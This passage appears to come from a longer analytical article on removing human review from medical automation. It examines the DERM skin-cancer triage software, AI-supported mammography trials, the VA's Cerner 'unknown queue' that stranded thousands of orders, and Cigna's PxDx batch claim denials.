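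At Earnshaw and colleagues' hospital, dermatologists checked 311 cases in which DERM had proposed a diagnosis and sent 80 patients for an appointment. Biopsies of 35 of these patients found four cancers that DERM had called benign: three basal cell carcinomas and one squamous cell carcinoma, a type that can spread. That is 1.3 percent of the cases checked, about four times the rate in the commissioned evaluation. With so few cancers, chance could explain much of the difference. The true rate could also be higher, because the 231 patients whom the reviewers discharged did not have biopsies.

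DERM also labelled three cancers, one of them an invasive melanoma, as actinic keratosis, a common pre-cancer. All three patients saw a dermatologist because this hospital sends actinic keratosis cases to the clinic. A hospital that put such cases in a slower queue might have found the melanoma late. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing human validation "may be premature".

Earnshaw and colleagues also worry about the cases that do reach a doctor. DERM's named diagnosis matched the biopsy in 28.6 percent of cases, while the dermatologist's matched it in 61.6 percent. This matters little for sorting, since the software over-labels on purpose, but a dermatologist who sees DERM's diagnosis may give it too much weight. They suggest that DERM should show only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign" to reduce the opportunity for automation bias.

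Staff at the evaluation's four sites found the second read reassuring, and some did not want to remove it at this stage. According to NICE's summary of the interviews with 18 health professionals, they were willing to remove it eventually if later data supported that. The economic results favoured removal. In hospitals, DERM returned £1.70 for every pound spent with the second read and would return £2.00 without it, and in a separate model, costs and health effects were slightly better at every site. But NIHR ARC KSS acknowledges that there was little data on the impact of missed cancers. Without that data, a model can't properly estimate the cost of missed cancers, so it will tend to favour removing the step that finds them.

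### Permission to do without it

NICE's committee at first recommended more research. Objectors argued that the committee had not followed NICE's process, and a resolution panel agreed. The panel decided that, under the framework for early assessments, the committee's findings should have led it to recommend DERM while researchers collected further evidence. NICE changed the recommendation, and its 2025 guidance (then numbered HTE24) allows the NHS to use DERM for three years.

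Under NICE's conditions, the company must generate the missing evidence, confirm every year that this is happening, and submit the results at the end. Hospitals must monitor DERM's performance and have a health professional check the results of people with black or brown skin. For everyone else, a professional's review is one of several protocols that hospitals can add "when necessary". The British Association of Dermatologists, in a statement quoted in The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*, recommended that all patients have some input from a dermatologist until there is further evidence.

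Under NHS England's guidance, a hospital should consider starting with a second read, and can drop it and move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". The guidance doesn't specify how many cases to check or how many errors to tolerate. Skin Analytics' page for hospitals, *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, calls the approach sensible and explains that the early period helps staff learn to take good photographs and apply the exclusion criteria. A team can learn both fairly quickly, and both matter because a blurred picture or an ineligible lesion could make even a good algorithm fail.

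Confidence in the practices is easier to get than confidence in the false omission rate, though. If a hospital checks its first 300 planned discharges and finds no cancer, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent. If the rate were one in 300, as in the four-site evaluation, the hospital would have a better than one in three chance of finding no cancer. The company counters, correctly, that second reads place a significant extra demand on specialists, whose shortage DERM was supposed to relieve.

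People with black or brown skin continue to get the second read throughout the three years. Skin cancer is much rarer in these groups, which account for less than 0.5 percent of UK diagnoses, so there are few cases to test the software on. None of the people in the 2023 Marsden study had black skin, and only 1 percent did in the 2024 study. The company's more recent data show no missed cancers among people with the two darkest skin types on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. NICE considers this encouraging but insufficient, because a small sample can hide a high miss rate. For example, if DERM had flagged all 20 cancers in a sample, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

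This exception is also a routing rule, and it works only if someone has correctly recorded the patient's skin colour before the software labels the lesion. Hospital records are not reliable on this. In the study by Earnshaw and colleagues, ethnicity was unknown for 16 percent of the lesions, and it is only a rough guide to skin colour even when known. NICE's experts advised researchers to measure skin tone with an instrument instead of judging it by eye.

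NICE relaxed one of its demands in March 2026. It had called a comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists reading photographs essential for its next decision, but now classes it as evidence that would further support that decision, according to the update notes in its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging*. The plan does now ask for data both with and without professional review. If no direct comparison is made, however, NICE may have to decide whether DERM is good enough without knowing precisely how it compares with the doctors it replaces.

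### Looking for cancers after discharge

A second read lets the hospital find at least some of the software's misses within days. After removing it, the hospital has to wait for misses to emerge, and usually looks for them among discharged patients who come back. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, the 2023 study by Thomas and colleagues, reported that no lesion discharged after DERM's assessment had returned to the same pathway and proved to be cancer, and gave the service's sensitivity as "100% to date". NIHR ARC KSS also checked the second readers' own discharges by looking at returns within six months, and found no sign of an error.

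Such a count can miss a cancer in several ways. A basal cell carcinoma can grow for years before it bothers the patient, and a patient with a letter saying the lesion is benign may wait longer than usual before going back to the GP. The GP may then refer the patient to another hospital or to the non-urgent clinic, and neither referral shows up in the first hospital's figures. If the patient does return to the same pathway, somebody has to establish that this is the lesion from the earlier photograph and not a new one beside it. Four lesions in the 2023 study came to one site twice and were cancer the second time, but only one of them, a melanoma, came back within six months. DERM had not discharged any of the four, but they show that a missed cancer can take more than six months to reappear, so a six-month check may not count it.

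For a random audit, the hospital would call back a random sample of the discharged patients for a dermatologist to examine in person. At a false omission rate of 0.5 percent, 2,000 examinations would reveal about ten cancers, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. That is a lot of appointments for one hospital, but not for a national programme that expects to save tens of thousands of them.

Results from hospitals that have dropped the second read are only now appearing. Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London presented the largest set at a dermatology congress in Vienna in the autumn of 2026. According to HealthDay, two hospital sites managed 8,391 patients on a pathway where DERM discharged benign cases without a clinician's review, and 86 percent of patients agreed to this. DERM discharged 31 percent of patients at one site and 25 percent at the other after exclusions. Dermatologists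 reading photographs discharged about another quarter at each site. The sites saved an estimated 2,851 hours of clinicians' time compared with face-to-face clinics.

HealthDay reports that false negatives were "rare" and that the team found no adverse outcomes "within available follow-up", but it doesn't say how many cancers were missed or how long the follow-up lasted. DERM must have discharged between 2,100 and 2,600 people. At a false omission rate of 0.5 percent, 10 to 13 of them would have cancer, and most of those cancers would probably grow slowly and cause no noticeable harm for a long time. A short follow-up would therefore probably find no adverse outcomes whether or not the software is as good as a dermatologist.

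The NHS is going ahead with DERM without waiting for longer follow-up. Skin Analytics announced in October 2026 that all 18 NHS trusts in the South East of England would begin using it from that autumn. The company calls this the largest deployment of autonomous medical AI in NHS history. Modelling for the project suggests that up to a third of urgent referrals could end before a first outpatient appointment.

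### One radiologist or two

Breast screening offers a better way to count misses, because a programme invites the same women again after a fixed period. A breast cancer found after a clear mammogram but before the next one is due is called an interval cancer. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* explains that some of these tumours were already there, hidden by dense tissue or looking like normal tissue, while others grew quickly after the screening. A single interval cancer therefore doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. But if a trial randomly assigns women to two ways of reading mammograms, fast-growing tumours should be about equally common in both groups, and a substantial difference in interval cancers will reflect how well the images were read in each.

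The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used AI to sort mammograms before radiologists read them in Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

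The final results are in a paper by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, reading:

| | AI group | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
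| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent and they found 29 percent more cancers at screening, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

The trial does not establish that AI screening reduced interval cancers, although several headlines presented the first row as a 12 percent cut. The researchers set out to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20 percent, a limit they chose beforehand. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI screening could plausibly have reduced interval cancers by as much as 35 percent or increased them by as much as 18 percent. The upper end is just inside the limit, so the trial met its aim. It gives good grounds to believe that one reader with AI misses at most slightly more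 cancers than two readers without it, and perhaps fewer.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer (p = 0.031), but it partly reflects extra cancers found at screening rather than fewer cancers appearing afterwards. A trial like this calculates sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by the sum of those and the interval cancers. The published rates work out to about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, against 262 and 93 in the other group. So AI screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the remaining 65 may be tumours that standard screening would have found one round later, and finding those early could help the women. Others may be tumours that would never have caused trouble, and treating those does harm. The next round of screening should help to separate the two, because earlier detection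 would leave fewer cancers to find in the AI group.

Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that MASAI tested one AI system on one type of machine, in one country and with fairly experienced radiologists. The trial did not record ethnicity, and it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the sorting and how much from the help the software gave the radiologists.

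Most importantly for auto-cleared cases, a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. When the software wrongly gave a tumour a low score, the radiologist could still spot it, and the trial counted any tumour found this way as a success. MASAI therefore supports using one reader instead of two, but it does not estimate what would happen to women with low scores if no radiologist read their mammograms.

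### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

The case for taking this further step started with simulations on old mammograms. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* reports one in which researchers calculated how many of the cancers found at screening would have been missed if nobody had read the mammograms with the lowest AI scores. Leaving out the lowest-scoring 60 percent of mammograms would have missed none of these cancers, leaving out 70 percent would have missed 0.3 percent, and leaving out 80 percent would have missed 2.6 percent. Missed cancers rise steeply beyond a certain point, so a small change in the cut-off can matter a great deal.

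The main evidence from working clinics comes from the AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, whose results Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in March 2026. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the study covered 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Under the AI strategy, a mammogram that the software classified as low risk counted as normal and no radiologist read it, while two radiologists with AI support read the rest. This cut the reading work by 63.6 percent. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the share of women called back for more tests rose from 4.8 to 5.5 percent, so the clinics would call back about seven more women for each additional cancer found.

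Radiologists read a third of the mammograms and found more cancers, probably because the AI support helped them with the ones they read. The total can therefore rise even if the strategy misses some cancers among the unread mammograms, as long as it gains more elsewhere. A woman whose tumour the software scored as low risk does not benefit from the better reading of someone else's mammogram. Detection rose with ordinary digital mammography but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds up a layered image of the breast.

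The women in the Córdoba study were probably safer than they would have been under the strategy alone. Every mammogram also went through standard double reading, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software. This is a sensible way to test a bypass, since radiologists can still catch cancers in mammograms the software has cleared, while researchers record what would have happened without the radiologists. But two radiologists can reveal only the tumours they see, and at Swedish levels of sensitivity they miss about a quarter. Those missed tumours would show up as interval cancers, and Allegretto's report gives no figures for interval cancers among the women with low-risk scores.

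Pressure to leave low-risk mammograms unread is likely to grow. The NHS also has two people read each mammogram, and the UK is 30 percent short of the radiologists it needs, according to a 2026 study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. Elías-Cabot and colleagues want further research on the legal and safety questions before programmes take this step. To settle the medical question, a trial would have to randomise women as MASAI did, leave the low-scoring mammograms in one group unread, and count the interval cancers in both groups over the next two years. It would need at least as many women as MASAI, whose 106,000 were only just enough to rule out a 20 percent increase in interval cancers.

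## Medical orders sent to a queue that nobody watched

At a veterans' hospital in Spokane, Washington, orders for medical care didn't reach the staff who should have acted on them. Nobody chose this, whereas hospitals that let software clear moles or mammograms did so deliberately and can debate the risks. In October 2020, the Spokane hospital, Mann-Grandstaff VA Medical Center, became the first in the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to switch to a new electronic record system from Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022. The system used fixed matching rules, with no machine learning, to send each order to its destination. Orders that it couldn't match went to a list called the "unknown queue".

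### How an order disappeared

The fullest account is VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022), a report by the department's inspector general. Suppose a doctor wanted to see a patient again in four weeks. The doctor entered an order, and a scheduler was supposed to see it and book the appointment. In the new system, the order could go astray like this:

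1. The doctor picked a location from a drop-down menu, which listed every possible location at the hospital, including those that did not match this type of order.
2. The doctor signed the order. The system accepted the signature and showed the order as successfully entered.
3. The system looked for a link between the order and the chosen location. Cerner was responsible for setting up these links in advance.
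4. If it found no link, the system moved the order to the unknown queue.
5. The system alerted neither the doctor nor the clinic, so the scheduler never knew there was an appointment to book.

The VA's older record system, VistA, would not let a doctor sign an invalid order and alerted the doctor to the problem, so the doctor could correct it while the patient's file was still open. One VA leader's briefing compared the new system's handling of these orders to a post office stuffing undeliverable mail behind a bush. Somebody had to find each order later, read the chart to see how urgent it was, cancel the order and enter it again.

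Four days after the switch, a radiology technician reported lost orders to Cerner because patients had asked about radiology services that nobody had scheduled. The next day, Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders from the changeover, when staff had retyped radiology orders from the old system. Orders kept getting lost, and by the end of June 2021 the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000. Of these, 8,531 were for radiology and 2,512 were for other services, such as follow-up appointments, heart tracings and referrals.

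### What happened to the patients

In June 2021, the Veterans Health Administration, the branch of the VA that runs its hospitals, began to check whether the delays had harmed anyone. Its staff assessed 1,286 orders from 273 clinicians and identified 149 adverse events:

| Level of harm | Definition | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Major | A permanent decrease in the body's functioning, disfigurement, or a need for surgery or inpatient care | 2 |
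| Moderate | A longer hospital stay or a higher level of care | 52 |
| Minor | No injury, longer stay or higher level of care | 95 |

One of the major events involved a homeless veteran with a history of depression and a recent positive screen for suicide risk. A psychiatrist restarted the patient's antidepressants and ordered a follow-up appointment in four weeks, but the order went to the unknown queue and nobody booked the appointment. Six weeks after the first visit, and two weeks after the follow-up was due, the veteran called a crisis line from a park and described a plan to use a razor. A hospital then admitted the patient to its psychiatric unit. Nobody can say whether the appointment would have prevented the crisis.

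Even a "minor" event could involve a long delay. One patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment about treatment and by then had been newly diagnosed with diabetic kidney disease.

The reviewers found roughly 12 adverse events for every 100 of the 1,286 orders they assessed. That rate may not hold for all 11,000 orders, because VA OIG does not explain how the reviewers chose which ones to assess. VA OIG also did not independently verify the reviewers' data.

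The first two rounds of the review took more than 450 hours, or about 21 minutes per order. A hospital leader estimated that staff spent 597 hours on their own review and on carrying out the orders. The Veterans Health Administration rated the queue's risk as major in severity, frequent and very difficult to detect.

### A queue without an owner

Until March 2022, staff in Spokane could not produce a list of the orders in the queue themselves, so a Cerner employee had to send them one every day. Some radiology staff had special access that let them find their own unprocessed orders, but other clinics depended on Cerner to tell them which orders had failed.

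Accounts differ on whether anyone at the VA knew about the queue before the launch. Cerner's customers had been discussing problems with it on a user forum since at least 2014, and one Cerner leader told investigators that all the company's clients had the queue and worked through it. Donald Remy, then the VA's deputy secretary, wrote that the department and Cerner had discussed it at a workshop in 2020. Cerner also produced a document asserting that a VA leader had approved the queue that January. But that leader denied knowing about it before the launch, and the VA could not produce the email that supposedly recorded the approval.

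Even if a VA leader did approve the queue, that would not have assigned anyone in Spokane to read it. Remy partly conceded this, blaming six weeks in which staff had not tended to the backlog and Cerner had not reminded them to. He called this "a shared failure of process, not technology". But the technology also failed, since the software told doctors that their orders had gone through.

### Repairs and recounts

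In September 2021, almost eleven months after the technician's report, Cerner removed the unlinked locations from the menu. In February 2022, it added an alert for doctors who tried to create an order with such a location. These changes did not empty the queue:

| Date | Orders in the queue | Hospitals counted |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020, average | 1,221 | Spokane |
| May 2022, average | 28 | Spokane |
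| 16 May 2022 | 206 | All VA sites using the system |
| 23 June 2022 | 5 | Spokane |
| 23 June 2022 | 522 | Six medical centres |

The two averages come from Cerner, the Spokane count for 23 June from a health official, and the other two counts from the inspector general. The inspector general's team found the 522 orders on the morning of 23 June, and the count became a point of contention. Later that day, the head of the VA's record programme met the team to discuss a draft of the report. He said that work on the queue was complete and that it contained 28 orders on average.

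The two figures may not contradict each other. Two weeks later, Remy gave 28 as the average for Spokane alone. If the Spokane count of 5 is correct, the other five medical centres had 517 orders between them. Staff in Spokane had been handling the queue for well over a year, while most of the other centres had only just switched. The Veterans Health Administration had predicted in October 2021 that each new site would need help with the queue for at least a year after its launch. So the 28 is reasonable evidence that Spokane had its queue under control, but weak evidence about the programme as a whole.

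A single morning's count also can't show how dangerous a queue is, because an order that arrived an hour ago counts the same as one that has waited for three months. VA OIG did not report how long the 522 orders had been there. In May, hospital leaders had told the inspector general's team that they followed the agreed procedure for clearing the queue but that some orders could still be left behind. Oracle Cerner's leadership told Congress in July 2022 that the software needed further updates, according to *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case* (Case, 2022).

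The report made two recommendations. The first, to examine why Cerner had not told the VA about the queue, closed in September 2022 as "not implemented". The second, to evaluate the queue and the repairs, closed as implemented in February 2023, according to VA OIG.

### The VA's objections

Remy accepted both recommendations but objected to much of the report. He argued that the queue was a failsafe, designed to catch undeliverable orders so that staff could correct them. The inspector general partly agreed. The final report no longer calls the queue a "dysfunction" and instead says that it works as intended but that its design and operation led to harm.

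Remy's defence of the queue itself is persuasive, because without one, an order the system can't deliver may leave no trace. Cerner's version for federal agencies had the queue switched off until May 2020, and the inspector general questions what happened to undeliverable orders before then. Remy also reported that hospital leaders in the Pacific Northwest were emphatically against removing the queue, because they had learned to work with it and found it useful. The inspector general replied that keeping or removing it was a false choice, since further work could reduce the risk.

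His claim that human error is the main reason orders go unfulfilled is less convincing. A doctor did choose the wrong location, but the menu listed it and the system accepted it, whereas VistA would have stopped the doctor at the signature step.

Remy also wanted to compare the number of unfilled orders in the new system with the number in the old one, VistA. The inspector general rejected this because VistA does not accept invalid orders. But schedulers can overlook valid orders in any system, so the comparison would have helped to show whether patients were worse off overall.

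The biggest disagreement about numbers was over the radiology orders. Remy wanted to leave out all 8,531, arguing that they came from walk-in patients, that clinicians had created them by mistake, and that they did not represent missed care. The inspector general countered that radiology staff still had to deal with every order. Most were for x-rays, which often need no appointment, so Remy was probably right about many of them. But the queue came to light because patients were asking about radiology services that nobody had scheduled, so at least some of the orders must have represented missed care. The number of orders that put care at risk is therefore probably between 2,512 and 11,043.

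### The same queue in military hospitals

The Defense Department uses the same Cerner software under the name MHS GENESIS. After the VA report, the department's inspector general looked for similar problems. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD’s Controls over the Processing of Patient Orders* (2025) found that the system sent 347,918 scheduling requests to its unknown queue between January 2021 and December 2023, more than 300 a day.

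No one was required to monitor the queue. The chief health informatics officer at the Defense Health Agency told the auditors that the agency did not monitor it because the misdirected requests were not thought to affect patient care. In an earlier job in San Antonio, the same officer had used a report on the queue to discover that some heart-related orders lacked a scheduling location, and the hospital had then fixed the fault. The agency still made the report optional, and clinicians at the two hospitals the auditors visited did not know that the queue or the report existed.

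The auditors checked patient records for a random sample of 110 of the 2,676 misrouted requests at these hospitals. They found no missed care in 106 cases. In 93 of these, the patient had received the care, and in 13, the patient or the staff had cancelled it. The other four patients had gone to outside facilities, and the auditors could not confirm whether they had received care.

Clinicians attributed this to a safeguard in MHS GENESIS. The order stays in the patient's chart, and only a separate request to book the appointment goes to the queue. The auditors found all 110 orders still in the charts, where a doctor could see them. Patients can also ask about an appointment they never receive, and the department's rules make them responsible for getting follow-up care. Neither safeguard is reliable, because a doctor has to open the chart or the patient has to ask about the appointment, and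 a homeless patient with depression may well not ask.

If one request in ten at these hospitals had led to missed care, the auditors' sample would almost certainly have included some examples. But the true rate could still be nearly 3 percent, which across all 347,918 requests would mean almost 10,000 missed appointments or tests. The two hospitals also may not have been typical, since the agency had recommended one and the auditors chose the other for being near Washington. The auditors declined to apply their results even to the other requests at these two hospitals, because the agency could not confirm that its data on the queue were complete or accurate.

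The audit also counted care as received without reporting how long patients had waited, so it would have counted the VA patient who waited 14 months for diabetes treatment. Some of the 13 cancellations are questionable too. The reasons for them included patients "failing to schedule the appointment", which might be expected if the staff who help patients with scheduling never received the request. The audit is therefore much better evidence that patients rarely missed care altogether than that nobody suffered from a delay.

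DoD OIG recommended that the agency check the queue at least every three months and alert clinicians before a faulty order goes there. The agency agreed to retrain staff to use the report, but argued that headquarters should not monitor the queue because the errors often came from users or from settings at one site. It said it would consider an alert, but not one that stopped a doctor from signing an order, because that might delay a test. This is a fair concern if the doctor does not know which location to choose. The inspector general found both responses inadequate and classed the recommendations as unresolved in July 2025. Even a check every three months would mainly reveal recurring faults, and would often come too late for a patient due back in four weeks.

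### The rollout since 2022

The military finished installing its system in March 2024. The VA stopped launches in 2023 and resumed them in Michigan in April 2026, according to Military Times' *After three-year hiatus, VA to resume rollout of new electronic medical records* (2026). The VA added 13 hospitals that year, for a total of 19, and plans another 26 in 2027. All hospitals now get one standard version of the system, because many earlier problems arose when hospitals modified it themselves, as ExecutiveGov's *VA Hits 2026 EHR Goal in Cleveland, Anchorage* (2026) reports. This may reduce mismatches, though each hospital presumably still needs its own list of clinics.

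Paul Lawrence, the current deputy secretary, said in November 2026 that the VA now monitors order queues more closely so that requests are not missed. He also reported "no critical patient safety issues" since the 2026 launches, according to MeriTalk's *VA Deputy Says EHRM Is Working and Back on Track* (2026). However, 147 of the 149 adverse events in the original review were moderate or minor, so an assurance about critical issues might not cover events like these. An Oracle executive told Congress that the company had not identified the system as the root cause of any incident after the 2026 launches, but that some reviews were still open and could change that, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Grills Oracle Over VA Health Record Costs and Patient Safety* (2026). Neither article gives a current count of the orders in the unknown queue.

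An association of VA physicians and dentists wants independent safety reviews before any more launches of the new health record system (Graham, 2026, *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system*). In an August 2026 letter, Baumgartner (2026), a member of Congress, asked the VA how it would resolve the inspector general's recommendations that had closed as "not implemented". One of these concerns Cerner's failure to disclose the queue.

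Donovan Smith and Butler report in *VA staff flag dangerous errors ahead of new health records expansion* that the VA has linked 4,601 cases of harm to the new record system as a whole. A VA spokesman said that more than 99 percent of the reported cases had involved no actual harm and that staff had been told to flag every potential issue. That would leave at most 46 cases of actual harm, but the VA's safety staff had classified 56 as major or catastrophic.

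One of the deaths linked to the system shows that watching the queues is not enough. A veteran in the Columbus area of Ohio missed an appointment in 2022, and the system failed to add his name to the list of missed appointments that staff used to reschedule and check on patients. His health deteriorated, and he died after entering a private hospital. Even if staff had read the list every day, they would have had to compare it with the clinic's original appointments to find him.

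## Insurance claims denied in batches

In Spokane, orders for medical care piled up because nobody was watching the queue. At Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, by contrast, a company doctor had to sign off on each denial made on medical grounds. Internal records suggest that the doctors spent about a second on each claim, which would make their review nominal, but Cigna maintains that they did review the claims.

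Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The best-known account of it is *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, which the investigative newsroom ProPublica published with The Capitol Forum in March 2023. It draws on internal documents and interviews with former Cigna staff. The system it describes matches codes against a fixed list, with no sign of machine learning.

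### From the bill to the denial letter

In the autumn of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a pain in his bones that would not go away. His doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D and ordered a blood test, which cost $350. A bill like this reaches the insurer with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis, and PxDx handles it roughly as follows:

1. The software looks up the procedure on a list that pairs tests and treatments with the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts them.
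2. If the diagnosis is on the list, the software approves the payment, and no person looks at the claim.
3. If it isn't, the software marks the claim for denial as not medically necessary and adds it to a batch for a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.
4. The medical director signs off the batch electronically.
5. Cigna sends the patient a denial letter with the medical director's signature.

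Former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors saw no patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Software alone decides the claims that match, but this has drawn little objection because the insurer pays them.

Before PxDx, a clerk entered a claim, a nurse screened it and a medical director reviewed it. A single denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna found it cheaper to pay the bills for inexpensive tests, so PxDx did not replace careful reading by doctors. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna hired in 2010 to find savings, led the team that created the PxDx list, which made denials cheap enough to be worthwhile for small bills.

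A 2014 presentation shows how this worked for one test of the nervous system, which Cigna was then paying for in every case without review. Staff estimated that adding it to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, which is less than the older procedure would have cost. They acknowledged "a negative customer experience" and possible extra costs for patients, and Cigna added the test.

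### A hundred hours for 300,000 claims

According to the records that ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That comes to 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours. A doctor who works full time puts in about 340 hours in two months, so one person could have approved all of these denials in less than a third of their working time. Other speeds give very different totals:

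| Time per claim | Time for 300,000 claims |
|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds (50 claims in 10 seconds) | 17 hours |
| 1.2 seconds (the reported average) | 100 hours |
| 12 seconds | 1,000 hours |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours |

At five minutes per claim, Cigna would have needed more than 70 doctors working on nothing else.

Three medical directors probably issued most of the denials. One denied about 60,000 claims in a single month, which would take 20 hours at the average speed, and 121,000 in the first two months of 2022. The other two denied more than 80,000 and more than 63,000 in two months. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

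The counts come from a spreadsheet column headed "PxDx". Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that the column listed denials, and the company did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Cigna has since told a court that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, but did not give another figure in that filing. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, a doctor would have only 12 seconds, which is enough time to compare two codes with a coverage policy they already knew, but not to read a patient's medical history.

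### Cigna's account

Cigna gives its most detailed defence in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which lawyers for both sides state their positions. The company describes PxDx as a way to speed up payment for covered services. When the codes do not match its policy, the claim goes to a medical director, who can approve the denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". Cigna argues that this review can be quick because the coverage policies already incorporate the medical research.

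The patient's medical record is not on that list. The two sides disagree about whether the doctors looked at the claim, but Cigna does not clearly contradict the former employees' statement that the doctors did not look at the patient's file. If the doctor sees only the codes and the policy, they can catch a software fault or an outdated rule, but they can't tell that the patient had a good reason for the test if the codes don't capture it. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked even basic details such as the patient's race and gender.

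Cigna also called PxDx a simple process that is "not powered by AI or an algorithm", in a statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025). In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Cigna is probably right that PxDx is not AI, but a computer that checks two codes against a list is following an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. The label makes little difference to a patient whose claim gets 1.2 seconds of attention.

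Cigna also argues that the harm is limited. PxDx covers high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments, and only "a small subset of services", according to a statement in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. Cigna says PxDx runs after treatment, so it never prevents care. It also says most patients pay nothing extra even after a denial, because its contracts mostly bar in-network doctors from billing them for the difference. The company told journalists that automatic payment also leaves medical directors more time for complex cases, according to the Oregon broadcaster OPB.

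These points reduce the stakes. A wrong PxDx denial is much less dangerous than a missed melanoma. But it still leaves a patient with a $350 bill or a doctor unpaid, and a patient who has had to pay for one test may hesitate to have the next.

Cigna describes PxDx as an industry-standard review and compares it to processes that Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, has used for years. Medicare and Medicaid do automatically stop payment of wrongly coded claims, but according to ProPublica, that system does not reject claims on medical grounds. UnitedHealthcare is a closer match, since Muney said he had built a similar system there before joining Cigna.

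Cigna calls the press coverage "biased and incomplete", and some of it was careless. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) presented PxDx as AI and described the 300,000 claims as "pre-approved", which ProPublica had not reported. Cigna's strongest argument against ProPublica comes from ProPublica's own article, which includes Muney's view that PxDx simply identified claims the company "had a right to deny". If he is right, a careful doctor would have denied most of these claims too. But Muney also told the reporters that the denials were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that", which contradicts Cigna's account of its doctors' work.

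### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer denies it for medical reasons. A former executive who helped conceive PxDx said that the team had thought it "might fall into a legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with state law.

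The main court case began in California in July 2023. By the time of Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), six patients were suing on behalf of everyone in the same position. They alleged that Cigna's doctors had signed denials in batches without opening patient files, although the company's policies promised a decision by a medical director. Their figures of 300,000 denials and 1.2 seconds came from ProPublica, so the complaint is not independent evidence for those numbers.

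Cigna asked the judge, Dale Drozd, to dismiss the case. At this stage, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) therefore does not establish how long Cigna's doctors spent on anything. It dealt with three claims:

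| Claim | Result in March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cigna owes the patients the benefits it denied | Dismissed for all six, because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment |
| Cigna broke its duty to follow the plan's terms | Continued for three patients |
| Cigna broke California's law on unfair competition | Continued for two patients |

The second claim depends on a promise in Cigna's policies that a medical director decides what is medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors used PxDx. Drozd rejected this argument. In his view, the policy's wording clearly rules out leaving the decision to an algorithm and having a medical director merely "push the button". He reached this conclusion even assuming that Cigna was entitled to the most deferential reading of its own policy.

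The third claim depends on a section of California's Health and Safety Code that allows only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional to deny a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. Drozd relied directly on the alleged speed, reasoning that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds per request could not even oversee the algorithm. If Cigna can show at trial that its doctors spent much longer, this part of the reasoning will be much weaker.

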